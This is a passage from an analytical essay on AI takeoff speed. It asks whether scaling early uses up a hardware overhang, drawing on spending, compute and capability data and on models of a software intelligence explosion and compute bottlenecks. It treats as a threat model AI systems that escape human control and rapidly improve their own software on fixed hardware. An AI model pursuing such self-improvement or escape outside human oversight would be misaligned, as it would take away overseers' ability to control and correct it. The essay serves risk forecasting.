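Even if a longer takeoff is worth the time given up for it, it may not be safer in every respect. Hadshar and Lintz admitted that more organisations would probably take part in a slow takeoff, and that powerful models would spread more widely than if one laboratory suddenly moved far ahead. They thought short timelines would partly offset this, because most of the leading developers would still be the same few companies.

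A slow takeoff can be riskier overall than a fast one, even if each developer is safer, because more developers may build dangerous systems. Suppose that in a fast takeoff one developer builds such a system, with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. In a slow takeoff, better safety methods lower the chance to 5 percent per developer, but five developers build such systems. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, which is slightly higher than in the fast takeoff.

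Developers use similar methods and would often succeed or fail together, so the total risk is lower than in this calculation, which treats their failures as independent. They could also share what they learned about safety. But a safety method protects people only from the systems built with it, and a slow takeoff gives careless developers time to catch up.

A slow takeoff could also mean a longer period of disruption. AI systems that cannot yet escape human control may still put many people out of work or help criminals attack computers. Governments might respond with sensible rules, as Hadshar and Lintz hoped, or they might become more hostile to one another and less able to cooperate. Even the takeoff Christiano calls slow would be many times faster than the Industrial Revolution. If a country needs three years to pass and enforce a law, six more months of takeoff will help only if the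 country was already close to finishing.

A fast takeoff would involve fewer developers, but one company might suddenly have enormous power, and it might get only one chance to make its system safe. People who mainly worry that the first dangerous system will escape control therefore have a strong reason to prefer a slow takeoff. The case is weaker for people who worry more about criminals, hostile governments or careless competitors, because a slow takeoff also gives those groups more time to get powerful AI.

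## Does using up the hardware early slow progress later?

An early speed-up adds time later only if developers lose part of their lead before dangerous AI arrives, so that the carry-over fraction x is below 1. They might lose it because a company that spends heavily now reaches the limits of its budget and the chip supply sooner, and can then grow only as fast as those limits rise. But early success may also raise the limits, because investors offer more money and chipmakers build more factories. Premise 5 requires early spending to use up the available money and chips faster than early success adds to them.

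### The prediction made in 2023

In April 2023, Stein-Perlman estimated that the compute for a language model's final training run cost about $40 million, when big technology companies were worth around $1 trillion. He expected developers to use far more compute within a few years, which would leave them less room for a sudden increase. He was puzzled that nobody had already paid for a billion-dollar run, and suspected that such a run required more than a willingness to spend.

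A company willing to risk 1 percent of its value could have afforded a run costing 250 times as much. If it could find the chips, that is an overhang of about 2.4 orders of magnitude on Stein-Perlman's preferred measure. On these figures, the overhang in 2023 was small only compared with what might come later, although Hadshar and Lintz thought it plausible that it was small. The developer of an AGI in 2023 could probably have trained a much larger one soon afterward.

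Christiano explained in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) how the room for rapid scaling would run out. If AI companies bought every available GPU at once, they could train bigger models the next year. The next increase would take longer because TSMC would have to make more chips, and the one after that would take longer still because somebody would have to build new factories.

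Christiano gave numbers for a related case, language model agents, which are programs that use a language model repeatedly to carry out a long task. He worried that companies might spend billions on the models but only millions on agents, which would leave easy improvements for later. He again guessed that half of the time lost would come back later (x = 0.5), but he was sympathetic to values from 0.1 to 1.

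For hardware, Christiano expected the opposite. He noted that the average return across all kinds of progress must be zero, because speeding up everything by a day brings advanced AI exactly one day closer. He thought software work and AI-specific investment probably gave back some time, while more or better chips had a strongly negative return, meaning an x above 1. So even on his account, early spending gains time later only while it goes into using existing chips.

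Christiano also imagined that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. He thought this would have reduced the risk, because increasing the budget much further would have been prohibitively expensive and AI would already have been using a much larger fraction of the world's computers. An intelligence explosion might therefore have been several times slower. He did not think speeding up AI in 2023 would reduce the risk in the same way. By then society was working much harder to adapt to AI, and developers were already on course to scale up by another five orders of magnitude.

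### How success brings in money and chips

If GPT-4 had existed in 2012, investors and chipmakers would also have seen a decade earlier how valuable computing power could be, and they might have built much more of it. AI Impacts lists other feedback loops in which AI progress leads to more progress, since good systems also attract talented staff and generate useful data. Frightening capabilities could slow progress by putting people off or leading governments to intervene. AI Impacts judged that the feedback loops speed up progress on balance.

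OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), describes the company's growth as a loop of this kind in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments fund the next round of compute. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it uses, grew from 0.2 gigawatts to about 1.9, and its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar believed that OpenAI would have gained customers faster with more compute. She described the loop again in August, in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, adding that the company learns from heavier use how to improve its systems.

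As a finance chief, Friar has reasons to present spending as something that pays for itself, and we can't tell which of two curves drives the other just because they rise together. But if Friar is even partly right, a company that impresses its customers a year early can also order its next data center a year early, and so keep its lead from one generation of models to the next.

Conjecture staff made a stronger claim in the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. They imagined a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20 percent a year to about $12 billion after ten years. But as a commenter had pointed out about their exponential curve, such growth does not lengthen a lead.

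The commenter is right if early success leaves the growth rate unchanged, but even a slight change in that rate can make the result very different. Suppose dangerous AI needs 1,000 times as much compute as developers use today, and their compute grows threefold a year, so it arrives in 6.3 years. Now suppose they triple their compute immediately, which puts them a year ahead.

| Yearly growth after the early tripling | Dangerous AI arrives in | Carry-over fraction (x) |
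|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6.3 years | About 0 |
| 2.7 times | 5.8 years | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 5.3 years | 1 |
| 3.5 times | 4.6 years | 1.7 |

If growth falls only from 3 to 2.5 times a year, people get the whole year back. If it rises to 3.5, they also lose time in the later period. Nobody can forecast spending on AI precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so any single value of x, including Christiano's, is very uncertain.

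Some evidence from other technologies points to a value near 1. A researcher who replied to Christiano in 2023 had studied large advances in AI and elsewhere, and found that they seemed to have no effect on the proportional rate of progress afterward, which would mean that a lead lasts. The work was unpublished and used a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, and the researcher still thought Christiano was probably right.

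Another participant in the Conjecture discussion said that using up an overhang is clearly good only if someone is almost certain to use it up eventually and doing so early changes nothing afterward. In particular, impressive demonstrations must not lead anyone to spend more, and longer experience with the better systems must not give researchers new ideas. The participant thought it was hard to be sure that these conditions hold, and events since 2023 make the spending condition look especially doubtful.

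### Spending and chips from 2023 to 2026

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025 and planned $725 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure averages about $180 billion per company, eighteen times the $10 billion that a trillion-dollar company would have risked by staking 1 percent of its value. The comparison is loose, because capital investment pays for equipment that lasts for years and mostly serves customers. Still, a forecaster who treated $10 billion as the limit in 2023 would have been badly wrong.

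Spending by the AI companies themselves has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of data on AI's growth, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips planned for a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Nesov estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and that the Abilene site could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷, or 200 times as many.

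| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | Since 2023 | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | Recent trend | 3 times |
| Computing power of a leading training system | 2022 to 2026 | About 3.6 times |
| Computing power of the largest data center | Since August 2024 | About 3.3 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | About 2.5 times |

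Chip sales have grown more slowly since 2024 than during a surge in 2023, which is roughly what we would expect from Christiano's account after companies had bought most of the chips they could get. But growth settled at a factor of two and a half per year, which is still extremely fast for an industry that has to build factories.

The leading AI companies could also use a larger share of the compute that already exists. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they started at a quarter and tripled their use every year while the world total stayed fixed, they would be using all of it in about fifteen months. Chipmakers have kept expanding production so far, and the companies can keep growing at their present pace only if that continues.

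Scaling up language models early seems to have enlarged the stock of hardware, contrary to premise 5, because the stock is very unlikely to have grown this much otherwise. If AGI arrives early enough, the stock at that point could still be smaller than it would have been when AGI arrived without the speed-up.

### Capabilities over the same years

Progress in AI capabilities has not slowed either. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. In a September 2026 update, it estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

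METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though in March METR published a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of a little over four months, using the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time.

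METR's measurements are of little use for judging the most recent progress. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest model it had tested was already at that limit. A slowdown or further acceleration during 2026 might not show up in these figures.

By late 2026, the general pace of AI progress had not visibly slowed. This counts against a simple version of the prediction, in which developers use up the easy growth within a few years and progress then slows. It counts less against Christiano's version, which compares the present world with one we can't observe, in which developers scaled up later. Progress between 2024 and 2026 might have been even faster if companies had entered those years with more unspent money and untried ideas.

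Reasoning models, as well as spending, may explain the acceleration. Developers began releasing these models in 2024 and train them to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of this training uses tasks whose answers a computer can check. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026) that tests have therefore become a worse guide to how good models are at everything else. Capabilities that nobody tests or trains for may have improved more slowly than the index.

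### Why scaling may still slow down

Spending cannot keep multiplying at this rate for long. Ten times the 2026 plans of the four big companies would be more than $7 trillion a year. When Altman tried to raise about that much for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). Epoch argued that investors will raise spending in steps, waiting for the results of each, and that the wait gets longer as projects get bigger.

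| What a laboratory needs | Its investment in compute | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data center | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
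| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with the longer waits, Epoch expected one around 2035. Epoch acknowledged that builders can sometimes go much faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. A year later, Epoch estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling every year, so the slowdown had not begun at OpenAI.

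Long waits for new hardware do not clearly strengthen the case for scaling early. They limit how fast the hardware supply can grow in the next few years, as Christiano expected, but the factories that an early success pays for may still open during takeoff. Friar wrote that OpenAI has to secure compute years in advance and commits capital in stages as it sees demand. If other companies do the same, impressive models in 2023 led to orders for chips that are still being delivered now.

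To estimate how much slower growth in compute would matter, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model based on METR's measurements. They assumed that a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They also assumed that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need compute too. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies

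growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes built with the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose in nearly a straight line with training compute, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers considered the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

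They then used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, reported by The Information, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Including the growth of OpenAI's research staff made little difference, and halving the growth in compute would still slow the growth in horizons by about 45 percent.

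If this is right, a shortage of compute does slow AI down, as the overhang argument requires. Whitfill and colleagues took the path of spending from OpenAI's forecast, so their model does not show whether early scaling causes the shortage. A company that had started later might have reached the same limit later, or it might never have persuaded anyone to finance so much hardware. Whitfill and colleagues also assumed that AI systems will not speed up research enough to make up for scarce chips.

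Nesov expects a similar slowdown. According to a summary of his post *Slowdown After 2028* by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), training compute would grow at a third to a quarter of today's pace from 2027–2029 onward. The amount of scaling that now takes about six years would then take 20 to 25. Developers would run out of natural text to train on at about the same time. Nesov's forecast assumes that AI will not have become a transformative commercial success by then, while the companies now building data centers are betting that it will.

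A long slowdown in chip supply would weaken the argument for hurrying today, as would an end to Moore's law. Contrary to Altman's view, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* expects takeoff to be slower if AI takes over all AI research only by 2045 than if this happens soon.

### The cost of running the models

Ord expects a slowdown because of how developers now improve their models. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he argued that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, improves models surprisingly little for the compute it uses. Most of the gain comes from letting models think for longer, and the developer must pay for that thinking each time someone uses the model. Meanwhile, growth in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, had stalled.

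In the 2026 discussion thread, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and then perhaps tenfold again. METR's horizons might also keep rising because companies spent more on running the models during tests. Ord thought scaling would matter perhaps half as much as it had before, but that developers might find a new way to use compute well.

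Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts much of Ord's analysis but disputes how long the cost will last. The price of reaching any level of capability falls quickly, so inference that is expensive this year may be cheap in a year or two. Epoch also considers the data on reinforcement learning limited, and thinks developers have probably made it much more efficient since the first reasoning models.

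Higher bills do not necessarily mean that AI is getting less affordable. According to Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, models use more compute partly because they are doing larger tasks, for which people would also charge more. Redwood Research estimated elsewhere that frontier models do tasks at the limit of their time horizon for about 3 percent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen. Models fail half of those tasks, and someone has to check the work, but even if that made them several times as expensive, they would still be much cheaper than people. Cost alone therefore seems unlikely to stop companies from using more compute soon.

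The supply of chips may be a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for running models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them, and predicted a shortage before long if the trends continued. Prices for the best models would rise, and many users would switch to smaller ones. A shortage makes it harder for a developer to expand suddenly, but it also makes new data centers and factories more profitable, which probably leads to more hardware a few years later.

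Chips can be scarce for customers and still be numerous enough to run an enormous number of AI workers. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Epoch estimated in October 2026 that the memory for AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time. With efficient open models, the number would be in the billions. If an AGI arrived at the end of 2027, needed as much memory per copy as those frontier agents, and belonged to a company with a tenth of the hardware, the company could run between 3 million and 17 million copies. Even after several years of early scaling, the first AGI would not be limited to a few copies.

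Forecasts of a slowdown have been premature before. In an earlier report, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected growth in the use of computing power to slow and researchers to turn to methods with narrower applications. Instead, developers found investors for much larger general models. The physical and financial limits are real, but this history is a reason to be cautious about predicting when they will slow progress.

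### Whether gradual spending prevented a larger jump

Defenders of early scaling can answer that waiting would have been worse. Suppose developers had kept the cost of training at $40 million until 2026, and then a striking result had persuaded a company to spend $10 billion. Its budget would have jumped 250-fold at once. Instead, companies raised their budgets over several years, and people had a chance to use and study the models in between. On this view, the steady progress since 2023 is a success, because developers used up the hardware overhang gradually.

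The money for such a jump might well have been available, but chipmakers produced today's AI chips in such quantities because AI companies ordered them. Without those orders, far fewer chips would have existed in 2026, and the company would have had to wait around two or three years, on Epoch's figures, for data centers and factory upgrades. Compute would have risen steeply over those years, which is more dangerous than the path developers took but less sudden than if money had been the only limit.

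Delaying AI scaling would have created a greater risk of hardware overhang if ordinary chips could have been used for AI. Companies would have kept improving processors for games, phones and scientific computing whatever happened in AI. The case for scaling early is therefore stronger if a late starter could easily have used those chips, but it is unknown how easy that would have been.

Early scaling probably removed one possible jump, since no company can again multiply its spending by 250 from a base of $40 million. It did so by building a much larger industry, which can now add more compute in a year than existed in the world a few years ago. Only the remaining growth matters to a developer deciding what to do today, and the risk that further scaling will draw in more hardware seems at least as large as the benefit of using some up.

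### What figures from 2028 could show

Ord, Nesov and OpenAI's projection all place the start of a slowdown between 2027 and 2029, so data for 2028 should be informative. If in that year the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter still grows about 2.5-fold, and the best score on Epoch's index still rises by about 14 points, then five years of heavy spending will not have used up the room for growth. That would favor the view that success creates room at least as fast as developers use it, and an x of 1 or more.

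If growth in chips falls to about 1.6 times a year, the growth rate will have halved on a logarithmic scale. Whitfill and colleagues' model then predicts that time horizons will also grow half as fast, which METR can check only if it has much longer tasks by then. But a slowdown will support the overhang argument only if early scaling caused it. Full chip factories, sold-out memory and a few AI companies already holding most of the world's AI chips would all suggest that developers had used up the spare hardware. A stock market crash, new laws or a decision to pause for safety would also slow progress, but wouldn't show that early scaling was responsible.

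Researchers could estimate how much hardware early success added by comparing capacity in 2028 with the plans that chipmakers and power companies had made before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Those plans are the best available evidence of what companies would have built without the boom, but they are imperfect because companies would have changed them for other reasons too. If actual capacity turns out to be many times larger than planned, the early speed-up will have left far more hardware for any AGI that arrives after 2028.

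Growth in chips might also slow while capabilities keep improving at the old pace. Better software would then be making up the difference, and a hardware shortage would no longer hold AI back the way the overhang argument assumes.

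## When AI does the research, does scarce hardware still slow takeoff?

Better software could make up for scarce chips during takeoff too, and much faster than it does today if AI systems did the research. The overhang argument assumes that the owner of an early AGI would have few chips to spare and would have to wait for factories to make more. But improving an algorithm doesn't require a factory. If the first AGIs could quickly find ways to do more with the same chips, building AGI early might bring the danger closer without making takeoff much slower.

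### How AI could speed up its own development

1. A developer trains an AI system that can do all the work of an AI researcher, from proposing ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results.
2. When training ends, the developer uses the same chips to run many copies of the system.
3. The copies find better algorithms, better training data and better ways to use the model.
4. With these improvements, the same chips can run more copies, or faster and more capable ones, which then look for the next improvements.

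Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff at Open Philanthropy, estimated in a 2023 talk at Anthropic how much research an early AGI could do on the chips used to train it. In his example, the chips could run 40 million forward passes a second, where a forward pass is the calculation that produces one word or part of a word. Even if the AGI needed a thousand passes to match one second of a researcher's thought, it could do the work of 40,000 researchers. At the time of the talk, only hundreds of people were working on the most advanced models at AI companies.

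Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The hardware can run one AGI, which writes one research paper a month, and every two papers double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same hardware can run two AGIs.

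Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two AGIs need three months to write the six papers, and four AGIs need four and a half months to write the 18, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AGIs finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together take eight months, by which time efficiency would in theory be infinite. Real software has limits, so progress would slow before then. Eth and Davidson call this second case a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems keep improving AI software on a fixed stock of hardware.

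### The growth equation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden describe the same process with an equation from the economics of growth. Leaving out some constants, it is

dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β).

S is the level of software, which doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies. L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a is a constant. The exponent α is the importance of thinking relative to experiments. A λ below 1 means researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster.

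Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S. If C stays fixed, the equation becomes

growth rate of software = constant × S^(λα − β).

Better software supplies more researchers, which speeds up growth by λα, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements, which slows growth by β. The ratio r = λα/β is called the returns to software research. Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r is above 1, the same time if r is 1, and more time if r is below 1. r is also the number of times software doubles when total research doubles.

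Davidson and Houlden use median values of 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 1.2. Each doubling then takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. In this median case, most of the danger comes from the jump in speed when AI takes over the research rather than from the acceleration afterward.

The estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. Davidson and Houlden raised this to about 4, because software also makes AI more capable and because developers can improve a model after its main training. They then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because hardware would no longer be growing and the easiest ideas would already have been found. Several of these adjustments are guesses as large as the original figure. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60 percent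 chance that it is above 1, so the evidence only slightly favors acceleration over a slowdown.

Eth and Davidson also point out that the sooner AI takes over AI research, the more likely r is to still be above 1, because r has to fall as software approaches its limits. An early AGI would have fewer chips, but it might have more easy software improvements left to find, which counts against rushing to scale AI.

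### Takeoff with a tenth of the hardware

Suppose somebody finds the missing method for AGI about two years sooner, when the leading company has a tenth of the chips it would have had later. It can then run only a tenth as many copies of the AGI. If research speed scales with the square root of the number of copies, each doubling of software takes √10, or about 3.2, times as long. Because this factor is the same for every doubling, takeoff does not stop, but one that would have taken eight months takes about 25.

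Davidson and Houlden's median values give a similar answer. With a tenth as many copies, the company does research about half as fast (10^0.3 is about 2). It also has a tenth of the computing power for experiments, which roughly halves the speed again, so each doubling takes about four times as long.

Other estimates of the effect on experiments are fairly close. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress, thought they would make progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute, a factor of about 1.7. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, discussing a post co-written with Mallen, put the factor at 2.5, based partly on poll questions. None of these figures comes from an experiment in which a company cut its researchers' compute.

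The time gained also depends on how fast research goes once AI takes it over. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and that AI would speed this up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the company's computing power triples every year, both before and during takeoff. Everything else is set to their median values.

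| Speed-up when AI takes over research | Ten doublings if AGI arrives later | Ten doublings if AGI arrives two years sooner | Late time gained | A late year must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 months | 25 months | 15 months | 1.7 early years |
| 8 times | 3 months | 10 months | 7 months | 3.7 early years |
| 32 times | Under 1 month | 3 months | 2 months | 11 early years |

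Scarce hardware slows takeoff in every row, and seven extra months could be very valuable to people who would otherwise have three. But they give up about two years for those months. The trade is worst when AI speeds up research the most, which is when people would most urgently need the extra time.

The example also favors the overhang argument, because the company reaches AGI early by finding a missing method rather than by buying more chips. It assumes equally good software in both cases, although two more years of research would probably have made the later AGI more efficient.

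In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, holding hardware fixed after AI takes over the research. They estimated a 60 percent chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means the amount that better software and more compute have together recently achieved in a year.

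If research went four times more slowly, a year that would have brought three years of progress would bring roughly nine months' worth. An extreme chip shortage could therefore slow some of their explosions to nearly the present pace. However, they don't have much confidence in the specific numbers and are especially unsure how far software is from its limits.

### When hardware and spending respond too

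Davidson's earlier model, built for Open Philanthropy in 2023, also lets spending and hardware research grow as AI becomes more useful. AI speeds up research before it can do all of it, which shortens the period between automating 20 percent and 100 percent of cognitive tasks by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson gave a 50 percent chance that this period would last less than three years and a 25 percent chance that it would last less than one.

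The takeoffs that last less than a year depend heavily on a quick increase in the share of the world's chips used for training. This supports the overhang argument, because developers who already use most of those chips for training cannot suddenly increase that share by much.

But the model does not support the general claim that an early takeoff is a slow one. Davidson's central estimate for training an AGI with 2020 methods was 10³⁶ calculations. If it took only about 10³¹, AGI would arrive sooner, and the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year would rise to about 40 percent. If AGI is easy to build, it is probably not much harder than the systems just before it, so developers would move quickly from one to the other. Davidson's model includes the shortage of spare hardware that Shulman and Sandberg counted on, but the smaller gap between partial and full automation can outweigh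 its slowing effect.

### Whether research needs more chips

Scarce hardware would be a much stronger brake if AI researchers could not make progress without large experiments. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a formula that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, applies to AI research:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

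Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is the labour of human or AI researchers, with today's level of each set to 1. When ρ is 0, as Davidson and Houlden assume, more labour can always speed up research, though by less and less. When ρ is negative, Y cannot exceed K × 2^(−1/ρ), however many researchers a company adds and however clever they are.

Because the ceiling is proportional to compute, a company with a tenth of the hardware has a ceiling that is ten times lower.

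| ρ | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today | The same with a tenth of today's compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 0.2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 0.6 times |
| −0.2 | About 30 times | 3 times |
| −0.1 | About 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 0 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Epoch AI cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and argued that a software explosion with this value would end before AI became ten times more efficient. If that is right, hardware controls the pace of takeoff much as the overhang argument requires, and a company with a tenth of today's compute could not maintain even the present pace.

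Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. In the manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also cover only the number of workers, not the effect of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that a company whose staff were all as good as its best employee would progress about six times faster than one whose staff were all average.

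He also argues that researchers need experiments, and that they can run more of them on the same chips as algorithms become more efficient. One objection is that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so their number stays the same. But training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so companies can run fewer experiments of that relative size than before, and progress in algorithms has not slowed.

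That is good evidence against a very strict bottleneck, but it comes from years when total compute was growing quickly. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale because nobody had worked at that scale before. With fixed hardware, there would be no new scale to explore.

A reader of Davidson's 2023 talk gave another reason to think compute is a bottleneck. Academic and open-source researchers far outnumber the staff of the leading AI companies, but they seem to have made relatively little progress on language models, presumably because they have less compute. These outside researchers also lack the companies' private knowledge and cannot all work on one plan, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hardware. AGIs might work around a hardware shortage by stopping failed experiments sooner, finding errors before a run begins, or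 predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 percent after allowing for compute bottlenecks. By an explosion he meant at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. He expects a bottleneck to matter mostly after AI has improved by several orders of magnitude. In that case, scarce hardware might prevent the most extreme outcomes but would do little to slow the first part of takeoff, when people have just begun to deal with AGI.

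### A smaller hardware overhang can mean a larger software overhang

A company that buys more chips to reach AGI sooner may leave easier software improvements for the AGI to find. Riché explores this in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. The model adds the logarithms of three quantities: the money a developer spends on training, the computing power each dollar buys, and the capability its software gets from that computing power. Takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed level.

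Each quantity has some room left to grow, which Riché calls an overhang. Because the total at the start of takeoff is fixed, a developer can shrink one overhang only by leaving another larger. Software has the largest overhang in the model, and AI can use it up fastest, since building a new supercomputer takes more than a year.

In Riché's model, higher spending also allows more copies of the AGI to run. A training run that costs 100 times as much produces an AI ten times as large, and the computer that trained it can run ten times as many copies. If research speed scales with the square root of the number of copies, the AGI's research goes about 3.2 times faster. When Riché made spending rise three times faster before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the effect of the extra copies, it rose only from 25.5 to 28.

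Riché set several constants arbitrarily and describes these numbers as illustrations, so their size means little. But Davidson and Houlden's equation gives a result in the same direction. Suppose a company reaches AGI with ten times as much hardware but software one-tenth as efficient. It can run the same number of AGI copies, but it has ten times the compute for experiments, which roughly doubles the speed of research. Less efficient software is also easier to improve, which speeds up research by another factor of about 1.8. Together, these make software improve about 3.5 times as fast at the start of takeoff.

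Spending more on existing chips still leaves fewer spare ones when AGI arrives, but the AGI can get more out of each chip by improving its software. Riché concludes that work on efficient software could slow takeoff, particularly work on scaffolding, the programs that help a model carry out longer tasks. Scaffolding can also make each AGI more expensive to run, so its owner may start with fewer copies.

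Riché makes an exception for long timelines. If developers would reach the limit of their spending before takeoff anyway, spending earlier does not change the mix of hardware and software when takeoff begins, but only gives people longer to study capable models. A reader added that the room for more spending grows as the world makes more AI chips, so raising spending early gives that overhang less time to grow. Riché agreed to consider changing the takeoff model. With a growing supply of chips, early spending could shrink the hardware overhang by more than it does in the model, though it would still leave more software to improve.

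### An AI that fills the world's computers

If Anyone Builds It doubts that a shortage of chips would last, because an AI that needed much of the world's hardware might soon find ways to run a thousand better systems on it. There may be room for that much improvement. A person uses about 100 watts, so if one AGI needed all of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity and better designs eventually made it as efficient as a person, the same electricity could power 19 million copies. This calculation doesn't show how soon anyone could find those designs.

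If the first AGI needed all the world's computers to run, it would add only one researcher, unless it was far more capable than any person. It would also use the chips that researchers need for experiments. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability halves about every six months. If human researchers kept up that pace and the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the world could run ten times as many copies each year, or a thousand after three years. Only then would the AGIs outnumber the hundreds of people already doing the research in Davidson's example. This substantial delay is the strongest argument for building AGI while chips are scarce.

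Developers probably can't make the first AGI start out short of hardware, because the chips that train it can run many copies of it from the first day. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection would be weaker than it sounds if the first AGI needed most of the world's hardware, but no one has given a good reason to expect that it will.

### Measurements from 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's staff used early chatbots for short pieces of code, and later coding agents could write and edit whole files. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025.

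Writing code is only part of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 35 percent faster. At 90 percent, it would go ten times faster, so most of the acceleration might come late and quickly.

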